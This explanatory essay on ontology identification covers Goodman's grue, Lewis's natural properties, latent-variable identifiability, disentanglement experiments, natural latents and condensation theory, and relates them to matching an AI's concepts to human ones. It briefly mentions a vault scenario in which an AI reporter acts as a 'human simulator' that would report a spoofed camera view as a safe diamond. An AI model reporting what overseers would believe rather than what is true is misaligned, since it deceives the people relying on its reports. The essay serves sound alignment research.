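The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about learning from past examples. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university course notes, defines an object as *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Those emeralds were also all grue. If they support the claim that all emeralds are green, they should also support the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the next one will be blue.

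Goodman argues that we cannot rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. He introduces a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone has observed them before now and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and bleen otherwise", which mentions a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between *projectible* predicates, which people may extend from old cases to new ones, and the rest.

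Goodman proposed that "green" is projectible because people have projected it so often, a property he called *entrenchment*. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem. Even if it did, the guidance for AI would depend on a model's training data. Human writing records which words people have projected, which gives a model trained on it some reason to favour "green", but a model trained on raw sensor readings has no such record.

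Green and grue lead to different predictions, and observing the next emerald will show which was right. Goodman's puzzle therefore shows only that finite past data fit more than one set of concepts, much as the training cases in the vault example fit two different reporters.

Metaphysicians have also invented strange objects that make no difference to any prediction. Eli Hirsch described speakers who have no word for cars but say "incar" for the part of a car inside a garage and "outcar" for the part outside. When a car drives out, they say that an incar has shrunk to nothing at the door while an outcar grew on the other side. They can predict the position of every piece of metal as well as anyone else.

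David Lewis held that any things, however scattered, make up a further thing. His example was the trout-turkey, which consists of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. On this view, trout-turkeys are real, but people have no reason to talk about them.

Daniel C's half strawberry plus half table is an object of the same kind. If Lewis is right, it exists just as much as the strawberry does, so existence can't explain why people have a concept only of the strawberry. Part of the explanation is statistical. The front half of a trout gives a lot of information about its own back half and almost none about the back half of a turkey. Incars are harder to dismiss this way, because one part of an incar gives plenty of information about the rest. They are odd because they grow and shrink when the metal has only passed through a door.

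### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis developed his own explanation in response to Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that even a perfect theory of the world can't determine what its words refer to, because many ways of assigning objects to those words make every sentence of the theory true. He thought that adding a rule, such as that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, doesn't help, because the words in the rule also need interpreting.

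Lewis replied that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others, and that when several interpretations fit people's use of a word equally well, the correct one assigns it the most natural property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *reference magnetism*. Under this theory, "green" refers to green and not to grue, and "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits.

Lewis took it as a basic fact, with no further explanation, that some classes of things are perfectly natural properties. This names what is missing but gives little help to anyone trying to match an AI's concepts to a person's. Suppose researchers find two candidate variables in an AI, one for a strawberry and one for half a strawberry plus half a table. They can declare the strawberry more natural, but the theory gives them nothing to measure, so someone who preferred the mixture could declare it natural with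 equal confidence.

In Lewis's defence, every theory takes something as basic, and he was explaining what makes reference definite rather than how to find out what a given word refers to. He also suggested a rough measure, on which a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, most of which he expected physics to discover. But a definition of "strawberry" in terms of particles would be enormously long, and a definition of the half-and-half object need not be much longer, so the measure only weakly favours strawberries. In the 1970s Lewis was content to leave "gavagai" unsettled, and wrote that people should be suspicious of any method that was supposed to decide objectively between rabbits and their time-slices.

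### Ripeness, table height and a rotation

Statisticians have an exact version of the problem, in which two agents with different concepts never disagree about any observation. Let z₁ be the ripeness of a strawberry and z₂ the height of a table, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Assume that they are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A camera image x depends on both through some function f, so x = f(z₁, z₂). Now define two new variables:

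z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

On a graph with ripeness on one axis and height on the other, this turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Applying the same formulas to z₁′ and z₂′ recovers the original variables, since (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 = z₁ and (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2 = z₂. A second agent can therefore use z₁′ and z₂′ as its latent variables and compute images with the function f′(z₁′, z₂′) = f((z₁′ + z₂′)/√2, (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2). For any kitchen, it computes exactly the same image as the first agent.

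The agents also agree about how likely each kitchen is. The probability density for two independent standard Gaussians is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre of the graph. The new axes leave that distance alone:

z₁′² + z₂′² = [(z₁ + z₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²]/2 = z₁² + z₂²

They don't stretch or squeeze any area either. Therefore z₁′ and z₂′ are also independent standard Gaussians, and both agents give every image the same probability, so no photograph can be evidence for one over the other. Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many such agents.

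However, their goals can differ a great deal. If z₁′ rises by one unit while z₂′ stays fixed, ripeness and height each rise by 1/√2, so an agent that tries to maximize z₁′ is pursuing a mixture of the two.

| What happens | Ripeness z₁ | Height z₂ | Mixture z₁′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strawberry ripens | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Someone raises the table | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The strawberry rots and someone jacks the table up high | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |

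For this agent, the rotten strawberry on the very high table is twice as good as the ripe strawberry on an ordinary one.

The second agent doesn't lack any information about strawberries. A person could label a few photographs for ripeness, look up z₁′ and z₂′ for each, and find that ripeness is always 0.71z₁′ + 0.71z₂′. These weights would also work on photographs too hard for the person to label, because the relation is the same everywhere. A correspondence between the agents is therefore still possible after the rotation, but designers can't assume that each of an AI's variables will mean something to a person and attach a goal to one of them. In a trained network, the relation may also be much more complicated than two fixed weights, in which case hard cases would again be a problem, as they were with the vault.

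### Theorems for more general models

Statisticians call a latent variable *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to harmless relabelling. Ripeness in the example above is not identifiable, partly because the Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. If ripeness and height were spread evenly over a fixed range, the points on the graph would fill a square. The square becomes a diamond relative to the new axes, and the new variables depend on each other, because z₂′ must be zero when z₁′ is at its maximum. A method that looks for independent variables could then reject the new variables.

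This is the idea behind *independent component analysis*, a technique for separating mixed signals. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the linear case, in which the rotation of the latent variables cannot be identified if they are Gaussian but can be if they are non-Gaussian.

The remedy fails if latent variables can combine in arbitrary nonlinear ways. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that infinitely many solutions always exist in that case, and they published a fuller account in 1999.

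Independence alone is not enough to identify the hidden causes of a picture. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the picture's left and right halves. Among all pictures with the same x₁, let u be the fraction whose right half is darker than x₂. Whatever x₁ is, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So x₁ and u are independent, and together they determine both brightness readings. If independence were the only test, the brightness of the left half would therefore count as a hidden cause.

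*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem. In a *disentangled* representation, each learned variable tracks one real factor, such as an object's position, and ignores the others. For any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions h for which h(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. A learner that receives only images can't tell whether z or h(z) generated them, so the variables it learns must be entangled relative to at least one of the two.

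The evenly spread ripeness and height show how to build such a function.

1. Stretch each variable separately until it follows a bell curve.
2. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, as before.
3. Undo the stretching.

The new variables are again evenly spread and independent of each other. Suppose a strawberry is riper than 84% of strawberries and the table is of median height. The first step gives 1 and 0, the second gives 0.71 and 0.71, and the third puts both new variables at the 76th percentile. Non-Gaussian variables do not rule out this mixing when the learner allows stretching of this kind.

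Locatello and colleagues call the result "perhaps unsurprising", and they don't conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice. Real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. The theorem shows that success requires *inductive biases*, which are assumptions or tendencies that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The biases must also suit the data, or they will favour the wrong solution.

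### An experiment with 12,000 models

To test whether existing methods had suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of images whose true factors they knew. Most of the images showed simple shapes or cars. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers and tried to rebuild the image from them. The six training methods added different penalties meant to make each number represent a single factor. The researchers ran each method 50 times at each of six penalty strengths, with a different random seed each time.

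On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one.

The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. How accurately a model rebuilt its images was a poor guide to how well it had separated the factors. They then chose a setting by its score on one run and compared it with a random choice on another. When both runs used the same score and the same images, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one 80.7% of the time. That fell to 59.3% on a different collection of images, and to 54.9% when the score changed too. The scores also don't always share a definition of disentanglement, as the longer version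 of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), emphasises.

These were small models with the same architecture, trained on toy images, so they are weak evidence about how a large modern network divides the world into concepts. They do show that the theorem describes a practical difficulty, because much of the outcome depended on chance even with methods designed to find the true factors.

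Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a simple classifier learn from fewer examples. This result bears on whether training would favour separate factors for their own sake, but they advise caution about it because their models did not reliably separate the factors.

### Extra assumptions that make the answer unique

Data from varied environments can distinguish between the two agents in the kitchen. Suppose the agents also receive images from a second place, where ripeness has variance 4 and table heights vary as before. Ripeness and height are still independent there, but z₁′ and z₂′ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a variance of 2.5 each, so their correlation is 0.6. If researchers require latent variables to be independent in every environment, they can reject the rotated description.

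Without that requirement, the new images would not count against the second agent. It could learn that z₁′ and z₂′ are correlated in the second place and still predict images as well as the first agent does. It can also learn that when someone raises the table by one unit, z₁′ rises by 0.71 and z₂′ falls by 0.71. To prefer height as a variable, researchers need a further assumption, such as that a single action usually changes few variables. Assumptions about how components behave over time can also help. Hyvärinen's annotated *Publications* include a 2017 method, developed with Hiroshi Morioka, that uses such assumptions to identify components.

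Standard theorems of this kind need 2n + 1 environments to recover n latent variables. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) showed that n + 2 can be enough to recover n chosen concepts without recovering the rest of the model. It treats an elementary concept as a direction in the space of latent variables. An environment is a set of images selected by a noisy measurement along one or more of these directions, such as images of dark red objects.

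Under their assumptions, the data determine each elementary concept except for its scale and zero point, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Identifying ten concepts would require twelve environments, even in a model with thousands of latent variables. But someone still has to filter the data, and a person who can pick out dark red objects already has the concept of dark red.

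Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, replaced the minimum number of environments with a condition on labelled classes. In their example, the class "shark" involves the concepts predator, sleek body and ocean, while "turtle" involves shell and ocean. They assume that the concepts are independent of one another within a class, and that the function from concepts to images is smooth and reversible but can otherwise take any form. The learner may not use more links between classes and concepts than the true model has. Under these and some technical conditions, comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each from all the concepts of the other. For example, it separates the shark's sleek body from the ocean and the turtle's shell.

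Zheng and colleagues add a condition called *structural diversity* to separate every concept that depends on the classes. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class involves that concept and the remaining classes together involve all the other concepts. One of their examples has three concepts and four classes, and uses a 1 to show that a class involves a concept.

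| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Concept A meets the condition because class 1 involves it, and class 3 involves both other concepts but not A. Concept B meets it because class 2 involves B and class 1 involves only the other two, and concept C meets it because class 1 involves C and class 4 involves only the other two. The learned concepts then match the true ones except for their order and a reversible change of scale in each.

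In the kitchen, one label might record the month, which affects only ripeness, and another the room, which affects only the table's height. This description has two links from labels to variables. In the rotated description each label affects both variables, so there are four links, and a learner limited to two rejects it. If no label affects either variable, the theorem instead requires similarly few links from concepts to pixels. Ripeness affects only the strawberry's pixels and height affects only the table's, but each mixture of ripeness and height affects both sets of pixels.

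Structural diversity fails if the classes overlap too much. If people define every breed of dog by barking and fur, comparing the breeds can't separate the two features. Zheng and colleagues say that other assumptions are still needed in such cases.

In tests on synthetic data, the method recovered the true concepts better when the data met the conditions than when they did not. On pictures of clothing, it found variables for a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. The true factors behind those pictures are unknown, so the researchers highlighted the variables with the largest variation and judged their meaning from how the images changed. The results are good evidence that the method can find variables people recognise, but weaker evidence that it finds the ones that produced the data.

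The labels also reflect a choice of concepts. Suppose a community sorts its kitchen photographs with one label that affects only z₁′ and another that affects only z₂′. The mixtures now require two links to the labels, while ripeness and height require four, so the same learner would recover the mixtures. Goodman's puzzle arises again because the method depends on which distinctions people have already drawn. Zheng and colleagues mostly used ordinary human categories as labels, such as kinds of clothing, animals and flowers.

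Every method that recovers ripeness and height therefore uses a preference that does not come from predictive accuracy. This might be a preference for independence, for few links, or for the distinctions in human labels. Researchers have also proposed *natural latents*, variables that account for all the dependence between parts of the data and can be recovered from each part alone. An AI's training may impose some preferences through the network's architecture or the amount of computation required, and these may favour human concepts. More photographs from the original kitchen would not show whether they do, because both agents would predict them equally well.

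## Theorems on when two agents' concepts can be translated

As the rotated kitchen showed, two agents can have different concepts and still translate between them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept is computable from the other's variables, without having seen them. The two agents, Alice and Bob, predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give every combination of values the same probability. Each agent also has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, and the two latent variables may be completely different. Alice wants to know whether hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

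The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

It is *redundant* over X₁ and X₂ if either one alone is enough to compute it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* has both properties.

### Why a mediator fixes whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if a variable M mediates and a variable R is redundant, then M determines R. The proof is short when X₁ and X₂ are the only observables and both properties hold exactly.

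Given any particular value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, so they always match. Suppose R is either red or blue, with probability p of being red given that value of M. Then f₁(X₁) would be red while f₂(X₂) was blue with probability p(1 − p). That never happens, so p must be 0 or 1. Each value of M therefore determines the value of R.

Bob's latent variable mediates by assumption. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's determines it. If Bob's is also natural, Alice's determines Bob's by the same argument, and the two variables are the same up to relabelling.

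Alice can check both properties inside her own model. This helps when Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, because she needs no access to the AI's internals. She only has to know that the AI makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ as she does, and that its latent variables account for the dependence between them.

No weaker condition gives Alice the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known it can't vary, so it is independent of X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of every latent variable Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too. Her variable is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

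Bob's choice works the same way as the latent variable that copied the left half of the strawberry image. Few real agents would memorise half an image and use it as a concept. The natural latent conditions are necessary only if Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge with the qualifier "absent further constraints". Real agents have limited memory and a history of training, so a concept that fails the conditions may still translate well between two of them.

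### A coin, a strawberry and a gas

Real data almost never satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. Let ε_med be the dependence between X₁ and X₂, in bits, that remains for someone who knows M. Let ε_red be a limit on the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows only X₁, or only X₂. Then the entropy left in R for someone who knows M satisfies

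H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is heads if at least half of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. The median is in serious doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. The uncertainty is then about one bit, which suggests an average uncertainty of roughly 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058.

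The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the first median by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, compared with its initial entropy of one bit. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

The bound is much weaker for the strawberry when the data are just two halves of an image. One half leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a strawberry, so the bound is 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, which is almost useless. Suppose instead that the image is divided into twenty patches, each red with the same probabilities as before, and that X₁ and X₂ are ten patches each. Ten patches leave less than 0.003 bits of uncertainty on average, so any variable that mediates between the two sets must leave at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the strawberry.

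How an agent groups its data can therefore determine whether a concept qualifies. Wentworth and Lorell find the same with a die of unknown bias. If each of 1,000 rolls counts as a separate observable, their bound is poor, because it grows with the number of observables. They expect a much better bound if the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500, since each batch gives about the same estimate of the bias.

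The die's bias is only approximately a natural latent, and how close it comes depends on how it is rounded. Rounding is necessary because no finite number of rolls determines the bias exactly. If the rounding is coarse, the two batches of rolls still share some information that the rounded number leaves out, and if it is fine, the batches may give different last digits.

Temperature is a better example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, the X's can be the detailed states of chunks that are far apart, each with a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of all the chunks, so the temperature is nearly redundant. Temperature also comes close to mediating, because the molecules move chaotically and the details of one chunk give almost no information about another beyond what the temperature gives. The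 chunks have to be far apart because neighbouring ones affect each other directly.

### Two sisters with no natural latent

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent Λ exists only when some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the heights of two adult sisters, measured in standard deviations from the average. Each follows a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.5. A variable that mediates between them is easy to find. Let F be a family factor that also follows a bell curve, and let each height be 0.71F plus an independent contribution with the same variance as 0.71F. The heights then have a correlation of 0.5 and are independent given F.

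But neither sister's height determines F, or any other fact about the family. For example, if we judged whether a family is tall by whether one sister is taller than average, the two sisters' heights would give opposite answers a third of the time at a correlation of 0.5. Other features fail too, because a bell curve with partial correlation gives some probability to every combination of height ranges, so a tall woman may have a very short sister. The two heights always agree only on a feature that never varies, and a constant can't explain the correlation.

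Allowing for error doesn't help much here, because the two heights share only about 0.21 bits of information. A constant contains no information, but it is perfectly redundant and leaves just those 0.21 bits unexplained, so it counts as a natural latent with an error of 0.21 bits. An error bound means little unless we compare it with how much information the observables share.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two agents can translate F from data on two sisters, even if both understand heredity and have a good concept of F. With two groups of 500 sisters, each group's average would determine F quite precisely, and the concept would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

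### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent variable to Alice's exists, but the proof doesn't give a way to find it or show that it can be computed quickly. Bob's latent variable may be an enormous collection of numbers. He also doesn't need a separate variable that matches Alice's, just as the AI that tracked every point in space didn't need one for the diamond's location.

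Concepts can also be "the same up to relabelling" and still lead agents to make different choices. Suppose every part of the data revealed both the ripeness z₁ and the table height z₂, and nothing else linked the parts. The pair (z₁, z₂) would then be a natural latent, and so would the rotated pair (z₁′, z₂′), because each pair determines the other. Under the theorem, the two pairs count as one concept, but an agent that maximises z₁′ will still prefer a rotten strawberry on a very high table.

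Redundancy is a serious restriction in the vault example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the left and right halves of the camera's video. Anything that each half determines on its own is a function of the video, so it has the same value whether the diamond is safe or a thief has put up a screen showing a picture of it. A natural latent over these two halves therefore can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

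A concept of the diamond itself would need different X's, such as the physical states of two parts of the stone. Wentworth and Lorell allow such X's. They put "observable" in quotation marks, and in their gas example nobody receives the positions of the molecules as data. But Alice and Bob must then already agree on the probabilities of those physical states, and an AI with a newer physics may not describe the stone in those terms.

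Agreement of this kind is more plausible for measurements, and there the theorem partly answers de Blanc's problem, in which an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics. Suppose the new theory makes the same predictions as the old one about measurements on two distant parts of the region, and the new theory's latent variables account for the dependence between those measurements. If temperature was a natural latent over the measurements, it must be a function of the new latent variables, whatever they are. This could also explain why learning that water is H₂O changed the concept of water so little. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check which of their concepts will survive a theory that nobody has thought of yet. A concept that passed the check could still be lost if the new theory changed the predictions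 it was based on.

They also give a reason to expect agents to settle on natural latents without trying to communicate. A natural latent contains the least information of any variable that mediates, and the most of any that is redundant. A system with a narrow channel between what it has seen and what it predicts would tend to keep only what mediates. A system that had to work with some of its inputs missing would tend to rely on information available from many of them. Both pressures favour the natural latent, if one exists. This is an intuition about how systems develop, and the theorems don't establish it.

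### Condensation and the cost of a question

A single natural latent can't represent a world in which different things share different information. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* deals with many latent variables at once, and it starts from the problem of storing information instead of translating concepts.

In *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's paper, Demski (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a known list, often several at a time. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

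It helps to put shared information in its own notebook. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, one notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice. A set of notebooks that keeps the amount fetched small for every combination of questions ends up divided by subject. Ordinary compression doesn't produce this division, because it only minimises the length of the whole file, which may have to be decompressed to look up one fact.

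In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables X₁, X₂ and so on, which Eisenstat calls *given variables*. The notebooks are latent variables. The *scope* of a latent variable is the set of given variables it contributes to, and each scope has at most one latent variable, Y_A for scope A. Every given variable must be recoverable from the latent variables whose scope includes it. A question is a set S of given variables, and its cost is

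score(S) = sum of H(Y_A | every Y_B whose scope B is wider than A and includes it), over every scope A that overlaps S

Eisenstat calls this the *conditioned score*. It conditions on the wider notebooks because the clerk always has them to hand when reading a narrower one, so the notebook on fluid mechanics can assume differential equations. A *simple score* adds up the entropies without conditioning, so its total is always at least as large.

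The score is at least H(X_S), the joint entropy of the answers, because the notebooks must contain at least as much information as the answers. If the score equals H(X_S) for every possible question, the system is a *perfect condensation*.

### Three words and a topic

In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens is then chosen at random from two words for that topic, cat and dog for animals or hammer and saw for tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Any single token contains two bits, because "cat" reveals both the topic and the choice of word. Two tokens together contain three bits, because they share the topic.

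Kirchner compares three ways of storing this.

1. Each token has its own notebook with the whole word in it, and nothing is shared.
2. The topic has a notebook with all three tags, and each token has a notebook with only its choice of word.
3. The topic's notebook has tags for tokens 2 and 3 only. Token 1 then needs a notebook with its whole word, because nobody could recover it otherwise.

The costs, in bits, are as follows.

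| Question | Joint entropy | Whole words stored separately | Topic tagged for all three | Topic tagged for 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one token | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three tokens | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A perfect condensation needs the right tags as well as the right information, so only the arrangement with the topic tagged for all three tokens is perfect. When the topic's notebook lacks a tag for token 1, a question about tokens 1 and 2 takes an extra bit to answer, because the topic is stored in token 1's notebook as well as in its own.

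A compressed file would hold all four bits in one block, which is perfect for a question about all three tokens. But a question about one token would also require reading four bits instead of two.

None of this works unless the questions come in groups. If visitors only ever asked about one token, every arrangement in the table would require two bits, and a separate notebook for the topic would not help.

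### Why two good condensations agree

If another agent condenses the same three tokens perfectly, using latent variables Z instead of Y, then by the argument from natural latents, the topic must appear in Z with the same scope.

Tokens 1 and 2 each determine the topic. In Z, only the latent variables whose scope includes both tokens, Z₁₂ and Z₁₂₃, can link them. Together these variables mediate between the tokens, so they determine the topic. By the same reasoning for tokens 1 and 3, Z₁₃ and Z₁₂₃ together also determine the topic. In a perfect condensation, Z₁₂ and Z₁₃ are independent given Z₁₂₃. Applying the argument again, with Z₁₂ and Z₁₃ in place of the tokens, shows that Z₁₂₃ alone determines the topic.

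The general theorem compares slightly larger units, each made up of a latent variable and every latent variable whose wider scope includes its own. In any two perfect condensations of the same given variables, the units for the same scope determine each other. The wider variables must be included because people can split information between notebooks in different ways. One person might write "first word on the list" in token 1's notebook, and another might write "cat". Given the topic, each entry contains one bit, but nobody can work out the second entry from the first without knowing that the topic is animals.

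This is Theorem 5.15 in Eisenstat's paper, and the version for imperfect condensations is Theorem 6.8. Kirchner numbers them 4.15 and 5.8. Theorem 6.8 limits how many bits of uncertainty can remain about one system's latent variables once you know a chosen group of the other's. When the scores aren't perfect, information can leak into latent variables with similar scopes, so the group usually has to be somewhat wider than in the exact case.

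*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes when the imperfect version gives a useful answer. A system is an *almost perfect condensation* if it has few latent variables, if any large enough part of a latent variable's scope nearly fixes that variable, and if the latent variables are nearly independent apart from what they share through wider ones. One example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each given variable is the sum of the rolls of two dice. It takes many sums to reveal a bias.

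How closely two such systems match depends on how different the scopes are within each system.

| Scopes within each system | Match between the two systems |
|---|---|
| Clearly different in both | Latent variables correspond one to one |
| Clearly different in only one | Each latent variable of that system corresponds to a group in the other |
| Possibly similar in both | A small set of latent variables in either system nearly fixes each one in the other |

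Eisenstat gives these results informally, without full proofs, and asks for less artificial examples.

Suppose one analyst records a randomly moving price at the end of each month, and another records it at the end of every four weeks. Both sets of records can be reasonable summaries, but their variables don't correspond one to one because the dates differ. The second analyst's records from around the end of a month still give a good idea of the price on that day. Eisenstat discusses such a random walk and expects a few variables in one summary to nearly determine each variable in the other.

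Ordinary scenes are harder. A person looking at a tree might use one latent variable for its position and rough shape, and others for its branches. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, an agent can miss one and still infer the tree's shape, so the two scopes are easy to tell apart. This is no longer true if a branch is a large part of the tree. Eisenstat thinks that the colours at different points of a visual scene will often have no almost perfect condensation. This gap is important because the argument for ontology identification is largely about objects like trees.

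### Where condensation fails or depends on its rules

Sometimes no perfect or even approximate condensation exists. Demski explains that this happens because two variables can become more dependent when somebody learns the value of a third.

For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end. Both switches are set at random, and the lamp is on when they are in different positions. Any two of the three variables (the two switches and the lamp) are independent, but together they determine the third, so all three contain two bits in total. In a perfect condensation, a latent variable shared by both switches would have to be computable from either switch alone. Because the switches are independent, only a constant meets that condition. The same is true of any other pair, so each variable needs its own notebook, and a question about all three takes three bits instead of two. With everything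 in one notebook, that question would take two bits, but a question about one switch would also take two bits instead of one.

Demski also doubts that the desk is a good model of thought. The score leaves out the clerk's effort in working out an answer, although computing time is one of the main limits on real agents. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by its results. If storage carries no penalty and clerks can choose what to fetch, the best library has a separate compressed answer for every question and no shared notebooks. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as fetching. If only storage were penalized, the best library would be a single compressed file. With both penalties, some division into shared notebooks might be best, but Demski leaves that theory for others to develop.

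Condensation still gives a more exact reason for having concepts than the general remark that memory is limited. The table of tokens stored whole and the arrangement with a shared topic predict the same words equally well, but they differ in how much an agent has to look up to use them. If an agent often needs answers to a few related questions, and everything it looks up takes effort, it has a reason to keep the topic separate.

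### Natural latents as a special case

Eisenstat's theory and Wentworth and Lorell's had similar aims from the start, but researchers didn't work out the mathematical relation between them in detail until 2026. Agreement between natural latents follows from agreement between condensations.

An exact natural latent Λ over X₁ and X₂ can be stored in a notebook with both tags, while X₁ and X₂ each get their own notebook. Answering a question about X₁ then requires H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) bits, which equals H(X₁) because X₁ determines Λ. A question about both variables requires H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) + H(X₂ | Λ) bits, which equals the joint entropy of X₁ and X₂ because they determine Λ and are independent given Λ. This arrangement is therefore a perfect condensation, and the same construction works for more than two variables if Λ's notebook has all the tags.

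Suppose two people have different natural latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same variables. Each can build a perfect condensation in this way. The agreement theorem then implies that the two latent variables with the widest scope determine each other, because nothing has a wider scope. So Λ and Λ′ are the same up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell proved this result directly.

If Λ is only approximately natural, both of its errors add to the score. The score is too high by H(Λ | X₁), the redundancy error, for a question about X₁, and by at most the sum of the redundancy and mediation errors for a question about both variables.

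Condensation also handles cases with more layers. Suppose there are two sentences of two words each. All four words are in the same language, and each sentence has its own topic. Every word reveals the language and the topic of its sentence.

No natural latent exists over the four separate words. The language satisfies the redundancy condition but not the mediation condition, because two words in the same sentence also share a topic. Adding the topics to the latent would satisfy mediation but break redundancy, because a word in one sentence doesn't reveal the topic of the other. A perfect condensation can handle this case by giving the language all four tags and each topic the two tags for its own sentence.

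We can recover something close to a natural latent by relaxing redundancy. The language and both topics together mediate between all four words, and they remain computable if any one word is missing, because the other word in that sentence still reveals that sentence's topic. More generally, for any group of given variables in a perfect condensation, the latent variables that contribute to at least two members of the group together mediate between all its members, and we can still recover these latent variables if any one member is missing. In a good but imperfect condensation, both statements hold approximately.

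The two theories rest on much the same requirement, that several parts of the data each reveal what those parts have in common, so they support each other less than two separate lines of evidence would. They also have the same trouble with the example of the sisters. In a perfect condensation, anything the two heights share would have to be computable from each height alone, and only a constant meets that condition.

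### Where the observables come from

Both theories start from data that someone has already divided into variables. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, describes both as attempts to show that agents who share a few given variables will also share many abstract concepts. The theorems identify which concepts follow from the given variables, but they don't explain why the agents should have those variables.

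Eisenstat avoided calling the given variables observables because, as Demski explains in the earlier review, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. The variables may be concepts that the agents already believe in rather than raw data. Eisenstat also considers Wentworth's theory too objective, and would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since a perfect condensation is unique in much the same sense as a natural latent. However, this uniqueness holds only relative to a given division of the data into variables.

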